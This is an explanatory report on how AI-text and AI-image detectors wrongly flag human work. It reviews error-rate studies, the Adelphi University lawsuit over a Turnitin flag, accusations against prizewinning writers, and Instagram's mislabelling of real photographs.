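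Epoch AI also measured how much AI text the detectors missed. They caught almost everything an AI model wrote from a short, ordinary prompt. Epoch AI then showed the model five passages by one of the authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each missed about a quarter. A detector with a low false positive rate can therefore still miss AI text from people who try to avoid detection.

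All of these human writers were established, published authors. A first-year student answering an assigned question may write text much closer to a chatbot's.

### Real applicants' essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on student writing. It uses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. Three of the six admissions cycles closed before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT (the third deadline fell one day after its release), so nearly every flag in those cycles was false. The ranges below cover those three cycles.

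| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

At the strictest settings, these rates for real applicants are low, though Pangram's is several times the 1 in 10,000 found in the company's own audits. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that the detectors made more errors on international applicants or on people who had taken an English test. This result and the Turnitin figures suggest that the gap Liang and colleagues found has mostly closed in the leading commercial products.

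The rate of false accusations depends heavily on which labels are treated as evidence of AI use. An admissions office that counted Pangram's "Mixed" verdict would have wrongly suspected about one applicant in eight in the worst year. Epoch AI got no "Mixed" verdicts on its 495 human passages. It used a later version of Pangram, which may explain the difference, but the published prose it tested may also be easier to classify than applicants' essays.

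Stray text can also affect the verdict. Isley and colleagues removed headers and copies of the essay questions before the main analysis, which changed 865 essays from an AI verdict to a non-AI one. Some of those applicants may have used AI, but an office that uploaded its files without this cleanup would have had many more essays flagged.

Smaller tests of coursework suggest the same but are weak evidence. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a guest post for Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, cites a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. By the same calculation as before, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 2%.

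### Free detectors

A teacher without a licence for a commercial detector may use a free one, and free detectors perform much worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. Each manuscript came in two versions, the writer's original submission to an editing company and the same text after a native speaker had edited it. One of the three researchers works for that company.

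Four detectors that used simple measures of word predictability flagged 99.8% to 100% of manuscripts from before ChatGPT, and the RoBERTa detector flagged 93%. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none, so a detector can use predictability without flagging most human writing. Park and colleagues ran each detector as its developers had released it, and a badly set cutoff can by itself ruin a detector that might otherwise be useful.

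A native editor's corrections did not consistently reduce false flags, which suggests that non-native phrasing is not the only cause. After editing, the false-flag rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with one detector, MAGE, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with another, Fast-DetectGPT. A student who pays for proofreading therefore can't know whether it will make a false flag more or less likely.

False accusations are harder to avoid in languages with few detectors of their own. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. One widely downloaded model, built for English, flagged 81% of human passages and generally scored human text as more AI-like than machine text. Classifiers retrained on Kazakh generally scored machine text as more AI-like, but at the usual cutoff of 0.5 they still flagged 8% to 10% of human passages. In any language, a cutoff that keeps false flags under a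 policy cap, such as 1%, for one group of writers may not do so for another.

### Short answers and polished drafts

A short text gives a detector less evidence. Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that a single fixed cutoff produces more false positives on shorter human texts, and proposed different cutoffs for different groups of text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which tested nine detectors, also found that false accusations are concentrated in short texts. One-paragraph exam answers are therefore poorly suited to AI detection, even with a detector that does well on essays.

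The same work shows that altering human text can cause detectors to flag it as AI-written. Most evaluations compare disguised AI text with untouched human text, but people also correct their grammar and change the formatting, and their text sometimes picks up invisible characters. When invisible characters were added, detectors flagged up to 98% of human documents.

Many students also ask a chatbot to improve the grammar or clarity of their own writing. GPTZero's classifier has a category for human text that an AI has polished, and it labels that category "AI". A flag on such a draft is correct if the university bans all AI help, but it is a false accusation if the university permits AI proofreading.

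A detector's percentage score may not help, because its meaning can be ambiguous. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), "98% AI-generated" could mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay, a 98% chance that the student used AI at some stage, or that 98% of the text resembles AI writing. A student who had a chatbot fix the commas might be guilty only under the second reading. Adam and colleagues give this ambiguity as one reason GPTZero has a separate "Mixed" category.

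Some academic venues let peer reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to generate them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) took human-written reviews that an AI had polished and ran them through a "humanizer", a program meant to disguise AI text. GPTZero flagged 65.6% of the humanized reviews as AI. Both GPTZero and Pangram flagged the reviews more often after humanizing, though Pangram only slightly. So an honest reviewer who used a humanizer to avoid a false flag would have made one more likely.

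Newer detectors may handle AI-polished text better. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes one that sorts text into human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated. It classified at most 3% of polished reviews as AI-generated and correctly identified 90% to 100% of AI-written reviews. The public demo reports only the AI-generated class and treats polished text as human-written. That suits a rule that permits polishing, but a 3% error rate is still six times a 0.5% cap.

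### A test that could justify discipline

Anyone who uses an AI-text detector first has to decide how many false flags are tolerable. Vanderbilt put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. The 1% false positive rate that Turnitin then advertised implied that about 750 of them were wrongly flagged. A rate of 0.1% would mean about 75, and 0.01% would mean seven or eight.

Confirming that a detector has a very low false-positive rate requires testing it on thousands of human-written essays. If it flags none of n independent essays, its true false-positive rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 essays with no false flags, or about 4,700 with one. Showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 with no false flags. The essays should come from as many different students as possible, because one person's essays tend to share whatever features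 trigger the detector.

A university would also need these numbers for each group of concern, because an average over all students could hide a high error rate for a small group. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) lists second-language writers and people with atypical writing styles among those who may face higher error rates.

The essays must be known to be human-written. Coursework from before November 2022 is the easiest source, but students' prose may have changed since then, partly because they now read so much AI text. Essays written under supervision would cover current students, though timed work tends to be shorter and rougher than coursework. Testing both would show whether the choice of source affects the false-positive rate. If the university permits grammar tools or AI polishing, the sample should include drafts that students have improved with them,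 and any flag on those drafts should count as a false positive.

An independent tester should set the detector's cutoff score on one batch of essays and measure its errors on a second batch that the vendor has never seen. The tester should also report how many students the detector would wrongly flag at least once over a whole degree. The report should include how much AI text the detector misses, including text that imitates a student's earlier work, because otherwise a detector that never flagged anyone would pass. The results would apply only to the version tested, since vendors can update their software without notice.

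Isley and colleagues' study comes closest to this test. It used several essays from each of its real applicants, many of whom were from abroad. But it covers a single master's programme and did not test essays that honest applicants had polished with AI. Even if a detector passed the full test, a disciplinary panel would still need other evidence about the student, because the chance that a particular flag is right also depends on the base rate of AI use.

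## What happens to students and writers who are wrongly accused

In November 2024, during his first semester at Adelphi University in New York, Orion Newby submitted an essay for a world civilisation course. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero. Newby said he had written it himself. Clearing his record took 14 months and a lawsuit. The ruling by the Supreme Court, Nassau County, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), describes what the university did at each step.

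### From a 100% score to a court order

Newby is autistic and belonged to an Adelphi programme for students with autism and related conditions. A tutor from the programme had helped him with the essay. Newsday reported that the essay drew suspicion partly because it seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby said its style came from his disabilities and the tutoring.

Newby's professor asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct grammar or generate text. Newby says he answered that he had not used it to write the essay. The professor reported that Newby denied AI authorship but said he did use Grammarly. Both accounts could be true if he used it only for corrections.

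The professor reported him to the academic integrity office the same day. Newby objected in writing and sent results from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, which his parents had run. Both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. Two weeks later the academic integrity officer told Newby he was responsible for a violation. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or Adelphi would block his course registration.

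The surprised professor emailed Newby that he had expected the office to review the file and make its own decision, but its system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed to the officer who had issued the finding. Two days later the officer denied the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

Newby sued in July 2025 in New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court. A judge there who reviews discipline at a private university decides only whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. On January 28, 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that Adelphi had failed on both counts. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation and left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser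 of his choice, ignored his two detector results and let the same officer decide both the case and the appeal. She annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from his record, but did not order the university to repay his tuition and costs, which he had requested.

Marber found that Adelphi should have considered the two favourable results, but not that they were accurate. She also did not decide whether Newby had used AI, whether Turnitin's score was right or whether universities may use detectors. A university that had the same 100% score but held a proper hearing and had a separate officer decide the appeal might have won. In *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record*, the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore draws the lesson that schools should have someone uninvolved in the original decision hear the appeal.

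Newby's penalty was only a workshop and a mark on his record, but his family said they had spent six figures on legal fees to remove it. Few students could afford that, so most who are innocent and lose an internal appeal presumably live with the result.

Students also lose these cases, sometimes for good reason. Ten weeks after Newby won, the Supreme Court, New York County, applied much the same test in *Fisher v New York Univ* (2026) and upheld New York University's dismissal of a nursing student. The university had concluded that someone else took his exams in several courses. In its appeal decision, the university cited computer logs and said he had admitted taking a pharmacology exam for another student. This was evidence of what people did, and the case involved no AI detector, whose score would show only what a text resembles.

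Many students who deny using AI are probably lying, so a university that accepted every denial would make a lot of mistakes. Do cites a survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text straight into their assessed work in 2026, up from 3% in 2024.

### Vanderbilt's decision and current university policy

Vanderbilt University's often-repeated figure of 750 wrongly flagged papers is a projection. The university applied Turnitin's claimed error rate to papers from 2022, before the detector existed (*Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector*, 2023). This was reasonable, since students had written nearly all of those papers before ChatGPT came out, but nobody knows how many of the projected flags would have led to an accusation.

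Vanderbilt had other reasons for switching the detector off. Turnitin had introduced it with less than a day's notice and at first gave universities no way to disable it. The company also did not explain what patterns the software looked for, so teachers could not tell students why their work had been flagged. Vanderbilt did not see other companies' detectors as a solution, partly because teachers would be giving students' work to firms with unknown privacy policies. Turnitin's product chief soon acknowledged that real-world use was producing different results from the company's laboratory tests and that teachers were confused about the scores, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

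Vanderbilt suggested that teachers look for invented sources, compare the essay with the student's earlier work and talk to the student instead of using the detector. Checking for invented sources is the easiest of these, though finding one shows carelessness or dishonesty, not necessarily AI use. Comparison with earlier work is riskier, because a student who has improved with a tutor's help, as Newby said he had, may look like one who has cheated.

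Universities still disagree about whether to use Turnitin's AI detector. Montclair State University stopped using it in November 2023 (*Automatic Detection of AI Writing*). The University of Waterloo, in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), cited research that found detectors unreliable and biased against students whose first language is not English. Idaho State University keeps the detector available, but its *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* repeats Turnitin's warning against relying on it alone. Arcadia University also offers it, and explains that Turnitin requires at least 300 words of prose and shows an asterisk in place of any score below 20%, to avoid false positives. Those limits would not have helped Newby, whose score was 100%.

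A rule that a score cannot be the sole evidence is only as good as the other evidence a university accepts. At Adelphi, the other ground for suspicion was reportedly that the essay was too advanced. If tutoring had made Newby's prose unusually polished, that polish could have both triggered the software and raised the suspicion. A teacher who has already seen a score of 100% may also read an essay less charitably. Do recommends that universities publish the false positive rate they assume and place the burden of proof on the process rather than on the accused student.

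### Writers accused in public and in private

A freelance writer has no integrity office to appeal to. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw describes sending a writing sample to a prospective client, who said several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw had more than 20 years' experience and said she had written every word. The client paid for the samples but hired someone else to write the full book proposal. McGraw blames the detectors, but the client told NPR the decision was based on experience and fit. Clients seldom have to justify such choices, so a writer in McGraw's position cannot easily prove that a false flag lost her the job.

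She has since given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her prose look more human. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes a similar admission by Alex Kirshner of Slate, who runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that his detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. He was more confident in The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, where he said Pangram calls a text AI-generated only "because we're extremely confident". By October, according to The Week, the company claimed to wrongly flag one text in 24,000 instead of one in 10,000. Nearly every recent high-profile accusation started with Pangram, according to The Atlantic, so it matters a great deal whether either rate holds for literary fiction. In March 2026 a major publisher pulled a horror novel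 days before its American release, partly because of a Pangram result. The Atlantic article raises the same concern as Young and colleagues, that people will trust a mostly reliable detector too much.

People may also misread Pangram's percentage, which is supposed to show how much of a text AI wrote. The software displays its confidence separately, but the essayist deBoer complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that many people read "100% AI" as 100% certainty.

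The Commonwealth Short Story Prize was one of two literary prizes that had to investigate their winners in 2026. According to Longreads (2026), critics accused three of its five regional winners, chosen from more than 7,800 entrants, of using AI for all or part of their stories. The organisers spent a month interviewing the winners and examining drafts, notes and time-stamped files. They did not run the stories through detectors, because of concerns about ownership and consent. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook (2026) announced that the organisers were satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories.

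By then the accusations had done damage. According to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, one accused writer, Aruparayil, asked who she could write for if readers were ready to "crucify" her over a detector result. A writer for UnHerd had treated her LinkedIn profile as grounds for suspicion, partly because its sentences often began in lower case while her story was flawlessly grammatical. But many people write more carefully for a competition than for LinkedIn. Granta magazine, which had published the regional winners, announced that it would stop doing so, according to Scroll.in.

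In October, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing, worth $13,000. Days later, The Atlantic reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of his story. The prize's investigators spent a month interviewing people and studying his drafts and document timestamps. They established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. They found "no evidence" of generative AI use, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026), and he kept the prize. In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), Kundizeza says some people still believe the Pangram score.

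The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners' work as 100% human. This is useful evidence that Pangram doesn't routinely flag this kind of fiction. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of such stories would still pass all 25 about 78% of the time, so the comparison can't show that the error rate is close to one in 10,000. Readers who trust the one-in-10,000 figure will find the Caine Prize's conclusion hard to accept, but if the rate for fiction like Kundizeza's is unknown, there is much less reason to prefer Pangram's score to a month's investigation.

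The Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, sees racism in the accusations, and NPR notes that all the writers accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite. There is little evidence that Pangram itself is biased. Besides the tests on second-language writers already described, *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites one in which the detector flagged none of 150 Pan African Review articles from before 2024. But bias can also enter when people choose whose work to check. If critics check African prizewinners more often than others, more African writers will be falsely accused, even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone.

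The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after investigating it, though he denied using AI. Brittle Paper reported that the eventual winner, Philippe Jaenada, admitted the day after he won that he had used AI. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) notes that Pangram has received credit for exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal.

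### What can clear an accused writer

Drafts and version histories are the most useful evidence because they record how a text developed. They are not conclusive, since someone can retype a chatbot's essay and produce a file with plausible timestamps. The harder a version history would be to fake, the more strongly it supports the student.

The detector in the earlier example flagged 900 AI-written essays and 90 honest ones. Suppose 80% of the honest students can produce a convincing history and 10% of the cheats can fake one. Then 72 honest students and 90 cheats have convincing histories, so a flagged student who has one is still slightly more likely to have cheated than not. If only 2% of the cheats can fake one, their number falls to 18, and a flagged student with a convincing history is probably innocent. These percentages are invented, but they show why an investigator should look for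 false starts, moved paragraphs and abandoned ideas, which are harder to fake than hours spent in a document.

A missing draft history is weak evidence of guilt unless the university told students beforehand to keep one. Some people write by hand or paste their final version into a new file. Newby's family described handwritten notes and hours of work with tutors who helped him refine sentences, according to The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*. A tutor who saw the essay develop could give better evidence than any detector, but the court's account of Adelphi's procedure mentions no interview with a tutor.

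Oral questioning can help when the questions concern choices in the text, such as why the student dropped a source or changed the order of the argument. But it mainly tests whether students understand what they submitted, and a dishonest student can study an AI-written essay before the meeting. An honest student may answer poorly because they are anxious, autistic or less fluent in speech than in writing. An adviser and advance notice of the questions would make the meeting fairer to that student, although the notice would also give a dishonest student more time to prepare.

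A second detector helps less than people expect. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays and their errors were independent, both would flag the same essay in only 1 of every 10,000 honest essays. If they always made the same mistakes, both would flag 1 in 100, and the second result would add nothing. Real detectors fall somewhere in between. They may have been trained on similar examples, and many measure predictability in the same basic way, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR.

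Liang and colleagues' older test of 91 TOEFL essays shows how much detectors' errors can overlap. The seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays (0.61 to the seventh power is about 3%), but they all flagged 18. Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily independent.

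When detectors disagree, as they did over Newby's essay, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A "human" result is weak evidence if the detector misses a lot of AI text. The Atlantic's reporter had chatbots write short articles and ran them through a humanizer, and Pangram rated every one as human. Either side can also keep trying detectors until it gets the result it wants, so a panel should ask for all the results and rerun the tests itself. Screenshots are easy to alter, and Spero has publicly accused one X user of photoshopping a Pangram results page.

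A chatbot is an even worse second opinion. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* reports that Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked Claude about one of the Commonwealth stories. Claude's answer was that a human had "almost certainly" not produced it unaided. Nobody had established how often Claude gives that answer about fiction that people wrote without AI.

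An appeal can correct these errors only if the person hearing it looks at the evidence again and is free to reach a different conclusion. It should also come before the penalty takes effect, since a student who wins after a registration deadline may still lose a semester. Published writers should likewise be able to show their drafts before anyone names them. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, told NPR that editors can use detectors to manage a flood of submissions if they check the findings, but that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". His approach protects a writer's reputation, though someone like McGraw could still lose the work.

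## Real photographs labelled as AI-made

In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. By the end of the month, photographers were finding it on pictures they had taken with cameras. The label was partly a response to a doctored video of President Biden in which, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, someone had looped a moment to suggest inappropriate behaviour. After reviewing the case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead people, rather than remove it. Meta's software looked for a tag in the file instead of assessing whether an edit could mislead anyone.

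### How a speck of dust set off the label

Adobe's Photoshop has a tool called Generative Fill, which uses an AI model named Firefly to repaint whatever area the user selects. Photoshop then writes a C2PA record into the file, including the name of the model. Instagram apparently read that record during upload and added its label. Meta told users only that it relied on "industry-standard indicators", so a photography news site uploaded a series of test pictures to find the triggers. These are some of the results in PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024):

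| Picture uploaded to Instagram | "Made with AI" label? |
|---|---|
| Film photograph with a speck of dust removed by Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photograph of a dog, with the dog replaced by a kitten using Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photograph of a temple, widened with Generative Expand | Yes |
| Photograph with a lamppost removed by Generative Remove | No |
| Picture generated entirely by DALL-E or Firefly | Yes |
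| Picture generated entirely by the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
| Screenshot of a picture from Meta's own generator, with Meta's visible watermark | No |

Meta gave the dust edit and the kitten edit the same label. A photographer could have removed the speck with the Spot Healing Brush, an older Photoshop tool, and got the same picture without a label. The C2PA record was accurate in both cases, since someone had used AI to edit the file. Meta introduced the error by reducing that record to "Made with AI", which many people would take to mean that a computer had generated the whole image.

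Generative Remove also runs on Firefly, but Adobe was still testing it, and it did not yet write C2PA data. Adobe told PetaPixel that it would add the data on general release. Photographers who had been removing lampposts without getting the label could then expect it, although neither they nor Meta had changed anything.

The best-known complaint came from Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* reports that the labelled picture was of a basketball game and that he had shot it on film 40 years earlier. Souza said he had not used AI to edit it. According to Mezha, he suspected that Adobe had changed its crop tool to require merging the picture's layers before saving it as a JPEG, and that this step had triggered the label. If he was right, the file already carried a wrong tag when it reached Instagram, and better wording from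 Meta would not have helped him.

Souza could not easily remove the label either. Ijaz reported in *Photographers Are Upset, As Meta Messes Up Image Labeling* that users could not edit the label and that it appeared on phones but not on the web. A photographer who checked a post on a computer could therefore miss it. The label later disappeared from Souza's pictures, according to heise online.

Eric Paré makes pictures by moving lights through the dark during a long exposure. Instagram labelled a set that he had shot on the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia as AI-made. The label threatened the main appeal of his work, because the pictures look otherworldly and viewers have to believe that he went there and made them. He told PetaPixel for its article *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) that he had used an AI program to remove noise, the random speckle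 in a dark photograph. The label stayed even though he had also posted a photo of the back of his camera showing the shot. When he uploaded the same pictures as screenshots, which carry no metadata from the original files, Instagram did not label them.

Meta accepted that the label had surprised people. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own account, says that even minor AI edits had triggered it. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. The new wording suited retouched photographs better, but it did not alone change which pictures got the label.

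Meta later moved the label for edited pictures off the post and into its menu, while keeping the label for generated pictures on the post. That would have spared Paré most of the embarrassment. But Data Phoenix objected that a real photograph with a slightly extended background would now be labelled the same way as one with a person added. Few people open a post's menu, so the photograph with the added person could easily pass as unedited.

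### Instagram's rules in December 2026

Mistakes continued after Meta moved the label. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, describes users finding the label on photographs after removing the background in the design program Canva, a task software could do long before generative AI. Meanwhile, some AI-generated pictures had no label. Meta has not made clear whether the cause is the metadata, an overly broad detection model or gaps in what other companies' tools record.

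Meta is also under pressure to label more. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) calls on the company to invest in stronger detection, show at scale where media came from, and write separate rules for AI-generated content.

On December 2, 2026, Meta extended its requirement that users label realistic AI video and audio to cover any AI-made picture that someone "could reasonably mistake" for a real photo. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* lists exemptions for cartoons and other clearly stylised work, and for minor edits such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction. If Instagram detects a picture without a required label, it stops recommending the picture to people who do not follow the account. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations for everything they post.

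A photographer whose picture is wrongly judged to be AI-made can now lose viewers as well as credibility. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that wider enforcement could produce more false positives, and quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right". The photographer can either declare that AI made the picture or request a review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

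Those two options give people an incentive to label real photographs as AI-made, because that may be the fastest way to get them recommended again. Instagram expects to process most reviews quickly, but KBY Technologies cites another outlet's estimate of a few days, and a news photograph may have lost most of its audience by then. Instagram also promises not to penalise posts for having an AI label. Souza complained in 2024 that Instagram had practically forced him to label a real photograph falsely.

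Instagram has made two other changes that should help photographers. It now warns users before they publish if it finds signs of AI, and shows which tool added them when it can. With that notice, Souza might not have had to guess about the crop tool. Instagram also has a "camera capture" label for pictures it can confirm came from a camera, which is close to what PetaPixel proposed in 2024. So far the label covers only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera, so Souza's film photographs and Paré's long exposures would not qualify.

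### Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube

The wording of Pinterest's label repeated Meta's original mistake. *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) announced a label for pictures that Pinterest detects "may have been generated or modified" with AI, so a retouched photograph and a wholly synthetic one get the same label. As at Meta, one trigger is metadata in a format set by the press-industry body IPTC. Pinterest also said it had developed classifiers to detect AI content that has no obvious markers, so a photograph with nothing suspicious in its metadata could still get the label. Users can choose to see less AI content, so a wrong label could mean fewer people see a picture.

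404 Media reported that the artist Zakuga was fighting to have an "AI modified" label removed. Pinterest does accept appeals through its support team, according to a platform-by-platform comparison by the software vendor Blotato.

TikTok announced in 2024 that it would automatically label content using Content Credentials (Fortune, 2024), so it is in principle exposed to the same error. TikTok users cannot edit or remove an AI label after posting a video, according to its help pages as quoted by Blotato. YouTube lets uploaders change their answer to its disclosure questions, except in three cases. Well-documented complaints about mislabelled real photographs are scarce for both platforms, perhaps because both mainly carry video.

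Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from complaints, because complaints do not show how many real photographs the platforms handled correctly. Indicator's audits measured the opposite error, failing to label AI-made posts. In one audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. A later test of more than 200 items also produced inconsistent results, with LinkedIn and Pinterest doing best. A platform can miss many AI posts and still label real photographs as AI-made, as Instagram has done.

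### Five detectors and 15 news photographs

Someone who doubts an unlabelled picture may upload it to a detector, which examines the image itself. For NewsGuard's audit, Blachez and colleagues tested five public detectors. They chose 15 authentic pictures related to the 2026 Iran war from sources such as Reuters, The Associated Press, The New York Times and Google Earth, and made two AI-edited versions of each. For the light version, they asked an AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary background details. For the heavy version, they asked it to change what the picture showed, for example by adding a missile strike to a ship or smoke to a nuclear site.

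ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each edited five of the pictures. Blachez and colleagues cropped Gemini's versions to remove the visible watermark, then ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each detector. They counted a score of 50% or more as an AI verdict.

| Detector | Real photographs flagged as AI | Lightly edited versions flagged | Heavily edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
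| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | Unclear |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The cell for Hive is unclear because NewsGuard gives its result as nine images and also as 73.33%, which would be 11 images.

The five detectors gave 75 verdicts on the real photographs, and 10 of them (13.3%) wrongly labelled a photograph as AI-made. This average doesn't describe any one detector well, because ScamAI made six of the errors. Without ScamAI, the rate would be four in 60, or 6.7%.

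Hive and Sightengine never flagged a real photograph, but they also missed more of the heavily edited ones than the other detectors did. Sightengine passed 10 of those 15 as real, so it would have given poor protection to someone checking a picture of a burning ship. AI or Not caught every heavy edit, but it gave one false AI verdict and flagged many cosmetic changes. The choice between Sightengine and AI or Not depends on which mistake does more harm. AI or Not did better than ScamAI on both measures, wrongly flagging fewer real photographs and catching more of the altered ones.

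The difference matters more when fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100 disputed pictures are heavily edited fakes and the rest are untouched. At the rates NewsGuard found, ScamAI would correctly flag eight fakes and wrongly flag 36 real photographs, so only 18% of its flags would be right. AI or Not would flag all 10 fakes and six real photographs, so about 62% of its flags would be right.

Fifteen photographs are too few to pin these rates down. By the same calculation as for the text detectors, a tool that flags none of 15 could still wrongly flag about 18% of real photographs. ScamAI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. The difference between its six errors and Hive's none is unlikely to be luck, but the audit cannot show that Hive has a lower rate than AI or Not, which made one error. All the pictures also concerned a single war, and detectors may do better on holiday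 photographs. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of real photographs, testers would need to run it on about 300 of them without a false flag.

The companies' advertised accuracy figures can't replace these test results. ScamAI claims 95.3% accuracy but was right about only 21 of the 30 pictures in the first and last columns (70%). AI or Not claims 98.9%, based on its own evaluation on a public academic dataset, and was right about 29 of the 30 (97%).

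### Why ordinary processing looks like AI

Camera sensors leave faint, irregular noise in a photograph, and a detector trained on real and generated pictures can learn to use this fine texture to tell them apart. Many ordinary kinds of processing remove or change the texture. JPEG compression discards fine detail, shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels, and blur and noise reduction smooth the texture away. After such processing, a real photograph may look more like the output of an image generator.

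The companies' explanations for their errors fit this account. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told Blachez and colleagues that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. AI or Not's chief executive also pointed to low image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, blamed resizing and compression, and added that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can make a real picture resemble a synthetic one. He noted that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. If so, the detectors are least reliable on conflict pictures, which are the ones people most want to check.

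Poor image quality cannot fully explain the errors, because Hive and Sightengine classified the same 15 photographs correctly. The audit did not directly test the companies' explanations. A tester could do that by saving one original at several sizes and compression levels and running every copy through each detector. Until someone does, a user should at least test the earliest and largest copy available, since a screenshot from a social media feed has usually been processed several times.

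Taking a screenshot of Paré's pictures removed Instagram's label, which depended on metadata. But a screenshot could make a detector more likely to flag the same pictures, because detectors depend on the pixels.

Retouching causes a different kind of disagreement. Ng said ScamAI will still call a real picture AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter on it. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its base model is meant to flag only fully generated or heavily edited pictures, and that the company sells more advanced models for lighter edits. That explains why Sightengine flagged few of the light versions, but not why it missed two-thirds of the heavy ones.

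### When a photographer has to prove it

People can mistake real photographs for AI-made ones without using detection software. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that judges disqualified an Australian photographer's genuine iPhone picture from a contest because it looked "a little AI-ish". By its account, the judges relied on their own impression. The article also describes a photographer whose black-and-white film picture disappeared from a forum after enough members became convinced that it was AI.

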